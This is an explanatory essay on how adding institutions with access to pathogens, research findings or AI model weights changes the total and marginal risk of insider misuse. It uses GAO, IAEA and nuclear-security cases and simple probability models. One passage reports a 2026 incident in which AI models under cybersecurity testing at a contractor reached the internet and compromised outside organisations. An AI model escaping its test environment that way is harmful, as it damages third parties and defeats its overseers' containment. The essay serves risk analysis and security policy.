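# How widening access to dangerous technical knowledge affects the risk of insider misuse

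## Insiders, institutions and the three things access can give

Insider misuse occurs when someone whose work gives them access to something dangerous deliberately uses, steals or discloses it against the purpose of that access. It may involve a pathogen, an unpublished research finding or an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Work on such things tends to spread because more laboratories, companies and agencies ask to take part, often for good reasons such as developing a vaccine. Each new institution brings its own staff, some of whom can then do harm that they could not have done before. Specialists in laboratory security have long had to judge how much risk an added institution brings, and AI developers now face the same problem.

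Suppose ten laboratories hold a dangerous virus and an eleventh asks for a sample. If it gets one, perhaps forty more people will have access to the virus. There will also be another freezer, another personnel office deciding whom to trust, and another place where an outsider can look for somebody who needs money. But nobody at the first ten laboratories becomes more likely to steal. And if the eleventh hires its virologists from the other ten, the number of people who have ever had access grows by fewer than forty.

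The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one insider misuse occurs across all the laboratories in a given period, say a year. The marginal risk is how much that chance rises when the eleventh laboratory joins. Governments have not always tried to estimate either. After the FBI alleged that an Army scientist had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the rapid growth of American laboratories for dangerous pathogens. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that several agencies had paid for new laboratories but none was working out the combined risk from accidents and misuse. GAO expected more laboratories to mean a larger pool of scientists with the relevant expertise, but wrote only that the risk from insiders "may also increase".

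### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person whose work gives them authorised access to something dangerous. Insiders can be employees, contractors, visiting researchers or a supplier's staff. The nuclear industry uses a similar definition. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), includes vendors, first responders and government inspectors who enter a site only occasionally. An institution therefore can't count its insiders from its payroll alone. When an AI developer rents its computers, technicians at the company that owns the data centre are also insiders if their job gives them access to the machines that store the model.

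A holder is an institution that has the dangerous material, information or model, or can use it. The definition includes "can use it" mainly because of AI. A university that sends questions to a model on somebody else's servers has no copy of the model, but its staff can misuse it, so the university is a holder.

Accidents are a separate problem from insider misuse. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) uses "biosafety" for the practices that prevent unintentional exposure or release, and "biosecurity" for protection against threats such as theft, misuse and diversion. The two overlap in places. WHO's definition of an accident includes negligence that leads to theft, so a technician who leaves a freezer unlocked has had an accident even if a colleague then takes a vial, which is insider misuse by the colleague. WHO also defines misuse loosely, as illegitimate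 or inappropriate use that departs from protocols or agreements. That would include a hurried researcher who skips a step, whereas insider misuse in the narrower sense requires intent.

Break-ins by outsiders are separate too, although an employee tricked by an outsider is harder to classify. The US Insider Threat Task Force's definition, reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats*, counts harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". The IAEA has a separate category for unwitting insiders, such as somebody who clicks a link in a forged email and so lets an attacker in. That case fits better with the break-ins, because the intent is entirely the outsider's. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, likewise lists laboratory accidents, insider misuse and cyberattacks as different threats, while granting that they overlap.

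It helps to count accidents and insider misuse separately because they have different causes. Even a laboratory where everyone is honest has accidents, and it has more of them as it does more work. Its exposure to insider misuse depends on how many people have access and what those people want. A combined figure for "incidents per laboratory" would hide this difference, and an institution could reduce one kind of incident while the other became more common.

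Insiders are also harder to stop than burglars. The IAEA names three advantages they may have: access to the place or the computer system, authority over other people's work, and knowledge of how the safeguards operate. One of these can be enough. For example, a manager at head office who rarely visits a site may still be able to give orders to its staff. The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* points out that an insider can also take months or years to plan.

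Access can also bring trust. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected failures from banks, armies, bodyguard units and nuclear plants. They report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They describe a "halo effect", in which managers assume that a well-liked colleague is trustworthy, and find that organisations with carefully selected staff tend to assume that disloyalty happens elsewhere. Background checks do less than managers hope, partly because some people turn to crime only after years in the job. In 1992, a trusted, long-serving employee at Podolsk in Russia committed one of the first well-documented thefts of weapons-usable uranium. These nuclear and commercial cases don't give a rate of insider misuse for biology laboratories, but they suggest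 that when another laboratory gains access, its confidence in its own staff is weak evidence that its share of the risk is small.

### Material, information and capability

An institution that gains access may receive material, such as a pathogen culture, or information, such as a method, a genetic sequence or a finding. It may also receive capability, meaning a tool that does part of the work for its user, in this case an AI model that a person can run or query. GAO drew the distinction between material and information from the anthrax investigation, noting that an ill-intentioned insider can carry material out of a laboratory or pass on what they know. Material and information behave quite differently once they leave the laboratory, and AI models fit neither pattern.

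Laboratories keep dangerous material under graded containment. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) is for agents that may spread through the air and cause serious or lethal infection, such as highly pathogenic avian influenza. It requires controlled entry, double self-closing doors and inward airflow. Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest, is for exotic agents that carry a high risk of life-threatening disease, such as the Ebola virus. Staff work in a separate building or sealed-off zone, use closed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, and shower on the way out. GAO explains that the levels describe containment rather than types of building, so the same bacterium may call for level 2 in a routine diagnostic test and level 3 in a riskier experiment. The levels are meant to prevent accidental escape. Controlled entry keeps strangers out, but inward airflow does not stop someone with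 a valid pass and a bad motive, so a high biosafety level does not show that a laboratory is well protected against insiders.

Material is easier to guard because it has a physical location. An inspector can look in the freezer, and a laboratory that leaves a programme can hand back its vials or destroy them. Living material is harder to account for because it multiplies, so a laboratory can have an accurate record of its vials but only an estimate of how many organisms they contain. GAO concluded that nobody can know the exact number of bacteria or viruses in a laboratory's stocks at a given moment, and that no inventory system then available could be completely effective.

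Information is harder to control than material in nearly every respect, because it is easy to copy and people can carry it in memory. When the eleventh laboratory gives up its vials, its staff take what they learned to their next jobs. The risk from sharing a finding therefore continues after the institution has formally stopped being a holder. However, knowing a method is usually not enough to carry it out, which also takes equipment, material and practical skill.

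Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts them using a very large body of data, and the resulting file can run to terabytes for the largest models. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. In a 2024 study of how to protect such files, the US research organisation RAND found that a thief would also need only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers fit into), which it may be possible to infer from the weights. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The difficulty of making the weights does little to protect them once someone has a copy. A leak also cannot be reversed, and RAND counted at least one that involved one of the most capable models of its day.

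The architecture is information. RAND notes that it is much smaller than the weights, that many more people need to know it, and that an engineer can leave a company with it in their head. The same AI company can therefore hold both a capability that is fairly hard to take out, in the weights, and knowledge that is easy to take out.

An institution can also have a model's capability without holding its weights. Most uses do not require access to the full weights, so the institution can send queries to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The developer can then log each query and close the account, but it cannot take back the information users have already received.

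| What the institution gets | Can an insider copy it? | Can the owner count the copies? | Can the owner recall it? | Is it usable without further skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material: a pathogen culture | Yes, by growing more, with skill and equipment | Vials yes, organisms no | Partly, if all the stocks are known | Rarely |
| Information: a method, sequence or finding | Yes, at no cost, even from memory | No | No | Rarely |
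| Capability: a copy of the model weights | Yes, though the file is large | Authorised copies only | No, once a copy is outside | Often, given computing power |
| Capability: permission to query the model | Not directly | There is no copy to count, but the developer can log use | Yes, except for the answers | Often |

The last column of the table affects which people should be counted. GAO divides insider risk into motive and ability, and few people have the ability to misuse a pathogen. Only some of the forty people at the eleventh laboratory could do much with a stolen culture, although any of them might pass it to someone who could. A model supplies part of the skill itself. To the extent that it does, the motives of people with no special training also matter, and the same forty staff represent more risk. The table entry is "often" rather than "always" because how far a model replaces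 expertise varies with the model and the task, and causing physical harm still takes physical work.

Comparisons between the two fields have another limit. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels for its models, which it compared to biosafety levels. It noted that the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels covered systems that nobody had yet built. The company therefore had to start following its policy before it could specify all of the precautions.

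### Acting alone and acting for somebody else

Some insiders decide by themselves to misuse their access, whether out of ideology, revenge or ego, or for money. Outside parties recruit others, or coerce them with blackmail or threats. The IAEA recognises all these routes, and Zhang notes that staff with legitimate access may act "maliciously or under coercion".

Outside biology, the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers roughly 1,100 malicious insiders in US cases of fraud, sabotage, misuse and theft of intellectual property, most of them from federal criminal courts. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders, or 14.0%, and 21.3% had colluded with at least one outsider, regardless of who made the first approach. These figures suggest that most insiders start on their own. But the sample includes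 only cases that became public and did not end in dismissal or settlement, and a competent intelligence service would presumably try to keep its recruits from being exposed. The recruited share could well be higher for pathogens or model weights, which are worth more to a state than to an embezzler.

Vetting does little to prevent coercion. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, and the managers complied. As Bunn and Sagan observe, no background check can stop people from protecting their families. The two-person rule also failed, because both managers were under the same pressure. Nuclear security experts tend to discount the threat of insiders acting together. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, none of the experts rated it as highly credible,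 although groups of insiders accounted for about 10% of the crimes in one database of thefts and other major crimes.

AI developers draw a similar distinction when they decide what to defend against. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its safety policy to place both "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" outside the scope of the security standard for its third AI Safety Level. Previously, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. An institution may still have measures against threats that are out of scope, but it could meet the standard in full and remain vulnerable to a capable employee, with or without a government behind them.

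The risk from the two sorts of insider grows differently as more institutions gain access. Suppose the ten laboratories discussed earlier have forty people each, and self-motivated misuse arises at the same low rate among everyone with access. Adding an eleventh laboratory of the same size raises the number of people from 400 to 440 and the expected number of such cases by a tenth.

Recruitment starts with an outside party, whose effort is limited. Suppose ten laboratories hold the knowledge and an eleventh gains access. An intelligence service can make one serious approach a year, and it chooses the laboratory where it thinks it is most likely to succeed. If the eleventh is at least as well guarded as the weakest of the ten, the service's chance of success stays the same. If the eleventh is weaker than all the others, the service goes there, and its chance of success rises to the chance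 of recruiting someone at that laboratory. In this simplified case, the chance of a successful recruitment depends only on how well guarded the weakest laboratory is, regardless of how many have access.

Real recruiters are probably somewhere in between. An intelligence service that can approach many people benefits from having more institutions to try and more staff with debts or grudges to exploit, so the recruited part of the risk should also grow with numbers, though more slowly than the self-motivated part. How much risk the eleventh laboratory adds then depends on how many people will have access and how its security compares with that of the weakest laboratory already on the list. Requests for samples seldom include either fact.

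## The probability argument that every added institution raises the total risk

In 2013 GAO and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) disagreed about whether extra laboratories raise the total risk. In a follow-up to its 2009 study of high-containment laboratories (biosafety levels 3 and 4), GAO accepted that modern containment technology had made such laboratories safer, but concluded that increasing their number "necessarily increases the aggregate national risk". OSTP officials read a draft and agreed with the recommendations, but did not agree that the risk had increased.

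OSTP also denied that the number of laboratories had grown. GAO had no reliable count of all the high-containment laboratories in the country, so it used the register of those working with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates because they could cause severe harm. The number on the register rose from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. This is only a rough guide, because the register omits laboratories that do not handle select agents, and an institution may register either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. GAO printed OSTP's letter but only summarised the technical comments that contained both objections, so its report does not give OSTP's reasons. OSTP may have seen no increase in risk because it believed the number of laboratories had not grown.

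GAO replied that its conclusion followed from probability theory. Every laboratory carries some risk of an accident. Newer safety controls may reduce that risk, but whatever remains at each laboratory adds to the national total. Because laboratories operate independently, opening a new one does not make the existing ones more dangerous, but it does raise the total. GAO said that it made no assumption about the size of the increase.

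### From accidents to insiders

That exchange was about accidents. In July 2014 testimony to Congress, GAO widened the claim, reporting that many experts expected more laboratories to raise the overall risk of "accidental or deliberate release". But in its footnote on the disagreement with OSTP, GAO repeated the reasoning about accidents almost word for word. The argument can also apply to insiders if its premises hold for them.

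One premise is that the risk at each laboratory is above zero. For accidents, GAO could point to actual failures. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had lost power at a new BSL-4 building in Atlanta, before any pathogens were inside, and leaking pipes at Pirbright in the United Kingdom had failed to contain a virus. Insider misuse is harder to recognise. Two days before GAO released its report, a BSL-4 laboratory in Galveston, Texas, announced that it could not account for a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes haemorrhagic fever. According to CIDRAP News' *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps* (2013), the investigation suggested that routine sterilisation had probably destroyed the vial, but a theft would also have left a vial missing. Even so, the premise is false only if the chance of misuse is exactly zero, which no vetting system can guarantee for forty people.

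The argument also assumes that a new laboratory adds more risk than it removes from the others. This assumption can fail when one laboratory replaces another. In 2009, for example, the Army was building a BSL-4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to replace an existing one, and GAO counted the two as one in its projection of the national total of such laboratories. The assumption can also fail for recruited insiders, since an intelligence service that can attempt only one recruitment a year gains nothing from a new laboratory as well guarded as the weakest of the others. "Necessarily" is therefore too strong for recruited insiders, although the risk from them probably does grow. It is fair for the risk from people who act on their own, as long as the new laboratory increases the number of people with access.

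GAO used "independent" to mean that a new laboratory does not raise the risk at the existing ones. In probability theory, however, two risks are independent if knowing that one laboratory failed does not change the estimated chance that the other did. GAO's conclusion can hold without statistical independence, because the chance of at least one misuse rises as long as the new laboratory sometimes fails in a year when no other does. But calculating that chance requires either assuming statistical independence or knowing how the risks are linked, for instance through a shared vetting system.

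### Calculating the total

Let pᵢ be the chance that at least one insider misuse occurs at holder i in a given year. The chance that this holder gets through the year without one is 1 − pᵢ. If the risks are independent, the chance that every holder does so is the product of these numbers, and whatever remains is the chance of at least one misuse somewhere:

aggregate risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together the terms for all the holders".

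Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder has a 0.1% chance of insider misuse each year. The table shows the results for 10 holders, for 230 (close to the number of US institutions with registered BSL-3 laboratories in the late 2000s) and for 1,000.

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one misuse in a year | Expected number of holders with a misuse in a year | Amount the next holder adds to the chance of at least one |
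|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.099 percentage points |
| 230 | 20.6% | 0.23 | 0.079 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.00 | 0.037 percentage points |

With 230 holders, there would be a misuse somewhere in about one year out of five, even though each institution would go a thousand years without one on average. Nearly all of them could have clean records going back decades and sincerely believe that their own risk was zero.

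The arithmetic also suggests how OSTP and GAO could both have been right. Suppose that better controls halve the risk at each of the 230 laboratories, from 0.1% to 0.05%, while seventy more laboratories open with the same controls. The total risk falls from 20.6% to 13.9%, so an official comparing the risk before and after could correctly say that it had not increased. Without the seventy new laboratories, however, it would have fallen to 10.9%. Somebody deciding whether to send a sample to the next laboratory needs to compare the risk with and without new laboratories, because the existing ones can adopt the better controls whether or not another opens.

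### What the next institution adds

To find the marginal risk, subtract the total without the new holder from the total with it. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

marginal risk = p of the new holder × ∏(1 − pᵢ) over the existing holders

The product is the probability that no other holder has a misuse that year. A misuse at the new holder determines whether any occurs that year only if there is none elsewhere. For the 231st holder, the marginal risk is 0.1% multiplied by 79.4%, or about 0.079 percentage points. The 1,001st adds less than half as much, because a misuse somewhere among the first 1,000 is already more likely than not.

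A small marginal risk is therefore poor evidence that expansion is harmless. Each holder from the eleventh to the 230th would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the total risk, but together they would raise it from 1.0% to 20.6%.

Whether the shrinking matters depends on the harm. Some harms need only one leak. Once somebody has posted a dangerous genetic sequence online, a second person who posts it does little further damage. The effect grows over time because such a leak is permanent. If each year's risk is also independent of the last, 230 holders have a 90% chance of at least one leak within ten years. A 231st holder has about a 1.0% chance of leaking over that decade, but adding it raises the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points, because somebody else will probably have leaked the sequence anyway. The added holder could still make the leak happen sooner.

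Other harms grow with each incident. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, and a second attacker at another laboratory would have added more victims. For such harms, the expected number of incidents is a better measure than the chance of at least one. In the example, the 231st holder adds 0.001 to the expected number each year, the same as the eleventh. Many cases lie between the two extremes. If a thief sells a culture to one group, other groups that want it may still lack it, so a second theft may do nearly as much damage as the first.

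Another advantage of expected numbers is that they can be added whether or not the risks are independent. Two laboratories that each average one incident every thousand years will together average two. Those two incidents fall in one year if the laboratories always fail in the same year, and in two separate years if they never do. The expected total is the same, but the chance that a given year contains at least one incident is twice as high in the second case.

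With 230 holders, the chance of at least one misuse in a year varies over a much wider range, from 0.1% if all of them fail together or not at all to 23% if no two ever fail in the same year. If they fail independently, it is 20.6%. The expected number of misuses per year is 0.23 in all three cases, although in the first case any year with a misuse would have 230 of them. GAO's statement that each laboratory's risk "adds to the overall risk" is therefore exactly true of the expected number of incidents. For the chance of at least one, adding the individual risks is a good approximation only while the total is small. Under independence, the sum is almost exact for ten holders, at 1.0%, but for a thousand it is 100%, when the correct figure is 63.2%.

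### Counting people instead of institutions

So far every institution has had the same risk, whether it employs five people or five hundred. This is reasonable for a burst pipe. But people commit insider misuse, so it makes more sense to start with the chance that one person with access misuses it in a given year. Call this q. If an institution has m such people, all with the same q and all acting independently, then:

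pᵢ = 1 − (1 − q)^m

For an institution with forty people to have a risk of 0.1% a year, each person's annual risk, q, must be about 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. The 230 institutions have 9,200 people in total, so the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − q)^9,200, which is again 20.6%. This formula does not include the number of institutions. If the same 9,200 people worked at 460 institutions of twenty, each institution would have about half the risk and the total would still be 20.6%. The total would also be the same if they worked at 23 institutions of four hundred.

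Splitting the same staff among more institutions therefore doesn't change the total risk unless it changes q. The risk a new institution adds depends on how many people it adds and how well it manages them. If it joins the 230 others with forty new people and the same q, it adds 0.079 percentage points, as before. With two hundred new people it would add about 0.40, and with ten only 0.02. If it had forty people but managed them so badly that q doubled, it would add about 0.16. If it hired its forty people from existing laboratories, it would increase the total number of people only if those laboratories filled the vacated posts.

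American figures show how much the choice of unit matters. According to GAO, the number of institutions with BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC rose 61% between 2004 and 2008, from 150 to 242, while the number of laboratories more than tripled, from 415 to 1,362. The number of people whom CDC had approved for access to select agents rose 24%, from 8,335 to 10,365. If q stayed the same, the expected number of insider misuses would have risen by about a quarter, but counting laboratories instead of people would have put the increase at more than 200%. In the last of those years, the institutions registered 186 more laboratories while the number of approved people fell by 108.

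These figures are an imperfect measure of insider risk. They include people who worked only in BSL-2 laboratories and omit another 4,149 people whom the Department of Agriculture had approved. They also count only the people with access at the end of each year, so they miss anyone who learned a dangerous method and then left. A headcount is still a better measure than a count of rooms, because the risk comes from the people with access.

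Giving everybody the same q is a simplification. GAO's total includes maintenance, security and IT staff, most of whom could not grow a pathogen, though some could steal one. Colleagues who plan a theft together are not acting independently. q also depends on how an institution vets, supervises and treats its people, so dividing a workforce can raise or lower it. Colleagues in a group of ten may notice when somebody starts to behave strangely, but a group that small is unlikely to employ a security officer.

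New laboratories can also raise q without adding any people. Intelligence officials told GAO that a determined scientist could easily take a small quantity of a select agent to a laboratory outside the select agent programme and grow it there. If so, a new laboratory that holds nothing dangerous could still make misuse easier for someone who works elsewhere. GAO's assumption that a new laboratory leaves the risk at the others unchanged would then be false, and the total risk would rise by more than the new laboratory's own share.

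### In proportion, or at some other rate

The total risk goes up if a new institution brings extra people with access, their chance of misuse is above zero, and its arrival does not make the other institutions correspondingly safer. The size of the increase depends on p or q, neither of which can be derived from probability theory. With 230 holders and a risk of 0.01% each, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is 2.3%. At 0.1% it is 20.6%, and at 1% it is 90.1%. All three figures are consistent with GAO's claim, so a government could accept the claim and still not know whether the next laboratory would add enough risk to matter. Evidence about p has to come from the record of past misuse.

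In 2009 GAO found that no federal agency was responsible for determining whether risk grows "in proportion to the number of laboratories", faster or more slowly, or how a laboratory's location or a shortage of resources might change it. The rules for select agents required each institution to assess only the risks of its own laboratories. No agency was responsible for determining the threat from insiders before an incident occurred, either.

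Total risk probably does not grow in strict proportion to the number of institutions. In the simplest model, where institutions are identical and independent, the expected number of incidents grows in proportion, but the chance of at least one incident grows more slowly. Either could grow faster if new institutions are riskier than existing ones, or if regulators have to spread the same effort over more sites. GAO's position on whether new laboratories are riskier has changed. Its *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony to Congress, said that safety and security risks would be greater at new laboratories with less experience. Two years later, GAO wrote that nobody knew how the risks of new and established laboratories compared. By 2013, it said that newer safety controls might reduce the risk of an accident at an individual laboratory. A new laboratory can have better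 locks but less experienced staff, and the staff probably matter more for insider misuse.

In 2009 GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor name a single body to determine, among other things, the aggregate risks of the expansion. The National Security Staff replied that this would not be a good use of national security resources, and GAO lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented. In 2013 GAO made two narrower requests, asking OSTP for regular assessments of what biodefence research the country needed and for a review of whether it needed national standards for building and running the laboratories. GAO marked both as implemented after OSTP described its work that May. Neither request required an estimate of the total risk, and in July 2014 GAO told Congress that no single agency was yet responsible for making one.

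## When the risks at different institutions are linked

The estimate of a 20.6% annual chance of misuse across 230 institutions assumed that their risks were independent, so a regulator could infer nothing about the others from misuse at one. Real institutions often use the same vetting system and contractors, and hire each other's staff. They also share inspectors, and one intelligence service may be trying to recruit from all of them. Some of these links lower the total risk and others raise it.

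### One fault at several institutions

Suppose ten holders each have a 1% chance of insider misuse in a given year. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one misuse is 9.6%. If half of each holder's risk comes from a single cause that produces misuse at all ten together, the chance is about 5.4%. If all of it comes from that cause, the chance is 1%, because misuse occurs either at every holder or at none.

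| Share of each holder's risk due to the common cause | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of two or more | Chance that all ten fail | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.43% | Practically zero | 0.10 |
| Half | 5.4% | 0.61% | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| All | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.10 |

In the middle row, the common cause has a 0.5% chance of occurring. Each holder then needs a 0.5025% chance of failing for its own reasons to bring its total to 1%. The chance that no holder fails is 0.995 × 0.994975¹⁰, or 94.6%, so the chance that at least one fails is 5.4%.

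A common cause makes years with a failure rarer, but more failures happen in each of those years. They average 1.05 failures if the risks are independent, 1.9 in the middle case and ten in the last. Having the failures in the same year helps if what leaks is a genetic sequence, because the first leak does most of the harm. It could be disastrous with live pathogens, because hospitals that could cope with one outbreak a year for ten years might not cope with ten at once.

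An eleventh holder with the same 1% risk raises the chance of at least one failure by 0.90 percentage points if the risks are independent, by 0.48 points in the middle case, and not at all if the common cause accounts for all of the risk. In all three cases, the eleventh holder adds 0.01 to the expected number of failures.

These figures hold each institution's risk at 1%, whatever its source. In practice, a shared supplier often adds a new risk. Suppose ten institutions, each with an independent 1% risk, hire the same contractor, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that someone there misuses access to all ten. The chance of at least one misuse rises from 9.6% to 10.0%. If each institution hired a different contractor with the same 0.5% risk, the chance would be 14.0%. On this measure, sharing one contractor is safer than using ten equally risky ones, but riskier than using none. The shared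 contractor is also a better target for someone recruiting insiders, so its own risk may rise above 0.5%.

Shared vetting works differently, because a flawed check rarely causes failures everywhere in the same year. It lets unsuitable people into all ten institutions, and they may act in different years or never. Suppose the vetting is equally likely to be good, giving each holder a 0.1% risk of misuse, or poor, giving each a 1.9% risk, and nobody knows which. The average risk is still 1%, and the chance of at least one misuse among the ten is 9.2%, only slightly lower than if the risks were independent. But after a misuse at one holder, the probability that the vetting is poor rises from 50% to 95%, and the estimated risk at each of the other nine rises from 1% to 1.8%. With 230 holders, the uncertainty also makes a difference before any misuse occurs, lowering the chance of at least one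 from 90% to 60%.

Several AI developers were affected by a shared fault in the summer of 2026, although it involved failed tests and not insider misuse. The start-up Irregular tests models for the leading AI laboratories before release, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with Irregular. The developers blamed a "misconfiguration" involving the company. An Irregular spokesperson told BBC News that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. When The Record asked whether the fault had affected other clients, Irregular said its investigation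 was continuing and declined to give details.

Anthropic's disclosure was therefore evidence about Meta, which it could not have been if the risks at the two companies were independent. The same kind of link could matter for insider misuse. Staff at Irregular, a contractor, are insiders at every developer whose unreleased models they can use, so one malicious employee there might be able to harm several developers. But if each developer counted these staff among its insiders, a government that added up the headcounts would count the same people several times.

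Staff who move from one institution to another also create double counting. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who did maintenance and carried supplies at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He told colleagues of his militant views, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported him. He was arrested in Yemen in 2010 for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Because all five plants admitted the same man, treating them as five separate chances of hiring somebody like him would overstate the number of such people.

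Moving between institutions can also make a person more dangerous, because warnings about them get left behind. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had justified suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years. Bunn and Sagan report that the army kept detailed personal files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved on. Officers at his previous post, the Walter Reed hospital, knew that they would not have to deal with him once he transferred. The officer who assigned Hasan told a colleague at Fort Hood, "You're getting our worst," according to the political scientist Amy Zegart in CISAC's 2017 panel discussion *Insider Threats*.

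That happened inside one army with one personnel system. Separate universities and companies may well share even less information about their employees. Each new institution that holds the dangerous knowledge gives the others one more place to send an employee they would rather not confront, so this link probably raises the total risk.

### Inspectors with more to inspect

Between 2004 and 2008, the number of BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC more than tripled, while the number of CDC inspectors rose only from 25 to 28. The number of laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to about 49. Over the same period, the programme's budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million, before adjusting for inflation. GAO found no evaluation of how these changes had affected the quality of oversight.

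The extra burden looks smaller if it is measured in institutions or people, which GAO's figures also allow.

| CDC's select agent programme | 2004 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 | +12% |
| BSL-3 laboratories per inspector | 17 | 49 | +193% |
| Institutions with such laboratories per inspector | 6.0 | 8.6 | +44% |
| People approved for access per inspector | 333 | 370 | +11% |

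Each of these ratios measures the workload only approximately. CDC inspects an institution before registering it and again every three years, so the number of institutions is the natural measure. But CDC also makes extra visits when an institution adds a laboratory or a new pathogen, so growth inside existing institutions creates work too. For insider misuse, the number of people matters most, and the ratio based on people barely changed. The inspection figures therefore show that oversight could have become thinner, but not that anybody became more likely to steal.

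If thinner oversight raises the risk at each holder, the total risk grows faster than the number of holders. Suppose 100 holders each have a 0.1% annual risk of misuse and the number of inspectors never changes. The expected number of holders where misuse occurs is 0.10 a year. If 100 more join at the same risk, that number doubles to 0.20. If the risk at each holder also doubles because inspectors visit half as often, it reaches 0.40, four times the original, and the chance of at least one misuse in a year rises from 9.5% with the original 100 holders to 33.0%.

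The same effect applies to a single newcomer. Let N be the number of existing holders, p the risk at each, and Δp the amount by which one more holder raises that risk everywhere. Then:

increase in the expected number = (p + Δp) + N × Δp

The part in brackets is the newcomer's own risk, and the rest is extra risk at the existing holders. If p rises in proportion to the number of holders, the 101st raises it from 0.1% to 0.101%. The newcomer adds its own risk of 0.101% and a combined 0.1% across the other hundred. Almost half of the added risk falls on institutions that had no say in the decision, and the newcomer's risk assessment would not include it. A government can avoid this extra risk by paying for more inspectors whenever it approves more laboratories.

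### What the argument about guards implies

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that extra guards could make a site less secure. Engineers make machines more reliable by adding redundancy, or spare parts that take over if others fail. Sagan described three ways redundancy can make a system less reliable: common-mode failure, social shirking and overcompensation.

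In a common-mode failure, one fault disables every part, including the spares. Sagan uses the example of airliner engines in extracts reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures would destroy the other engines. If each engine also had a 1% chance of failing, and the aircraft could fly on any one of them, the chance of a crash would be 1.0% with one engine, fall to 0.8% with two and rise to 1.2% with three. Boeing made a similar calculation before giving its 777 two engines instead of three or more.

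For a guard force, the equivalent of the engine fire is a guard who helps the attackers. In 1984, two of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. Officials had added guards at her residence because of death threats, and one of the killers was one of the new guards. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

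Social shirking means that people take less care when they expect others to do the job. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than a hundred people had reviewed it, and Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the problem. Overcompensation means taking larger risks because a system seems safer. Sagan used it to explain the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather. Managers who worried about one rubber seal were reassured by a second one behind it, but the cold had weakened both.

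Matthew Bunn, later Sagan's co-author, replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004). He accepted the warning and added that a site that hires in a hurry may cut background checks and training, and that it competes for recruits with every other site doing the same. He cited interviews suggesting that this had happened at some American nuclear plants after 2001.

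But Bunn also argued that larger forces can handle insiders better. A site can require that nobody performs a critical task alone only if it has enough people. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, whereas a force of twenty would be barely weakened. Guards who expect to win are also more likely to stay and fight.

The disagreement depends heavily on how fast each guard's effectiveness falls as more guards are added. Sagan's illustration began with one guard who was 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness for each guard added, so a force of six was useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added, and the force as a whole became much more effective and never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, its effectiveness rose to almost 100% and stayed there.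 Bunn thought multiplication was more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, but he knew of no public data to settle the matter. Mock attacks could supply some of that data. At the 2017 panel, Sagan recalled that the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

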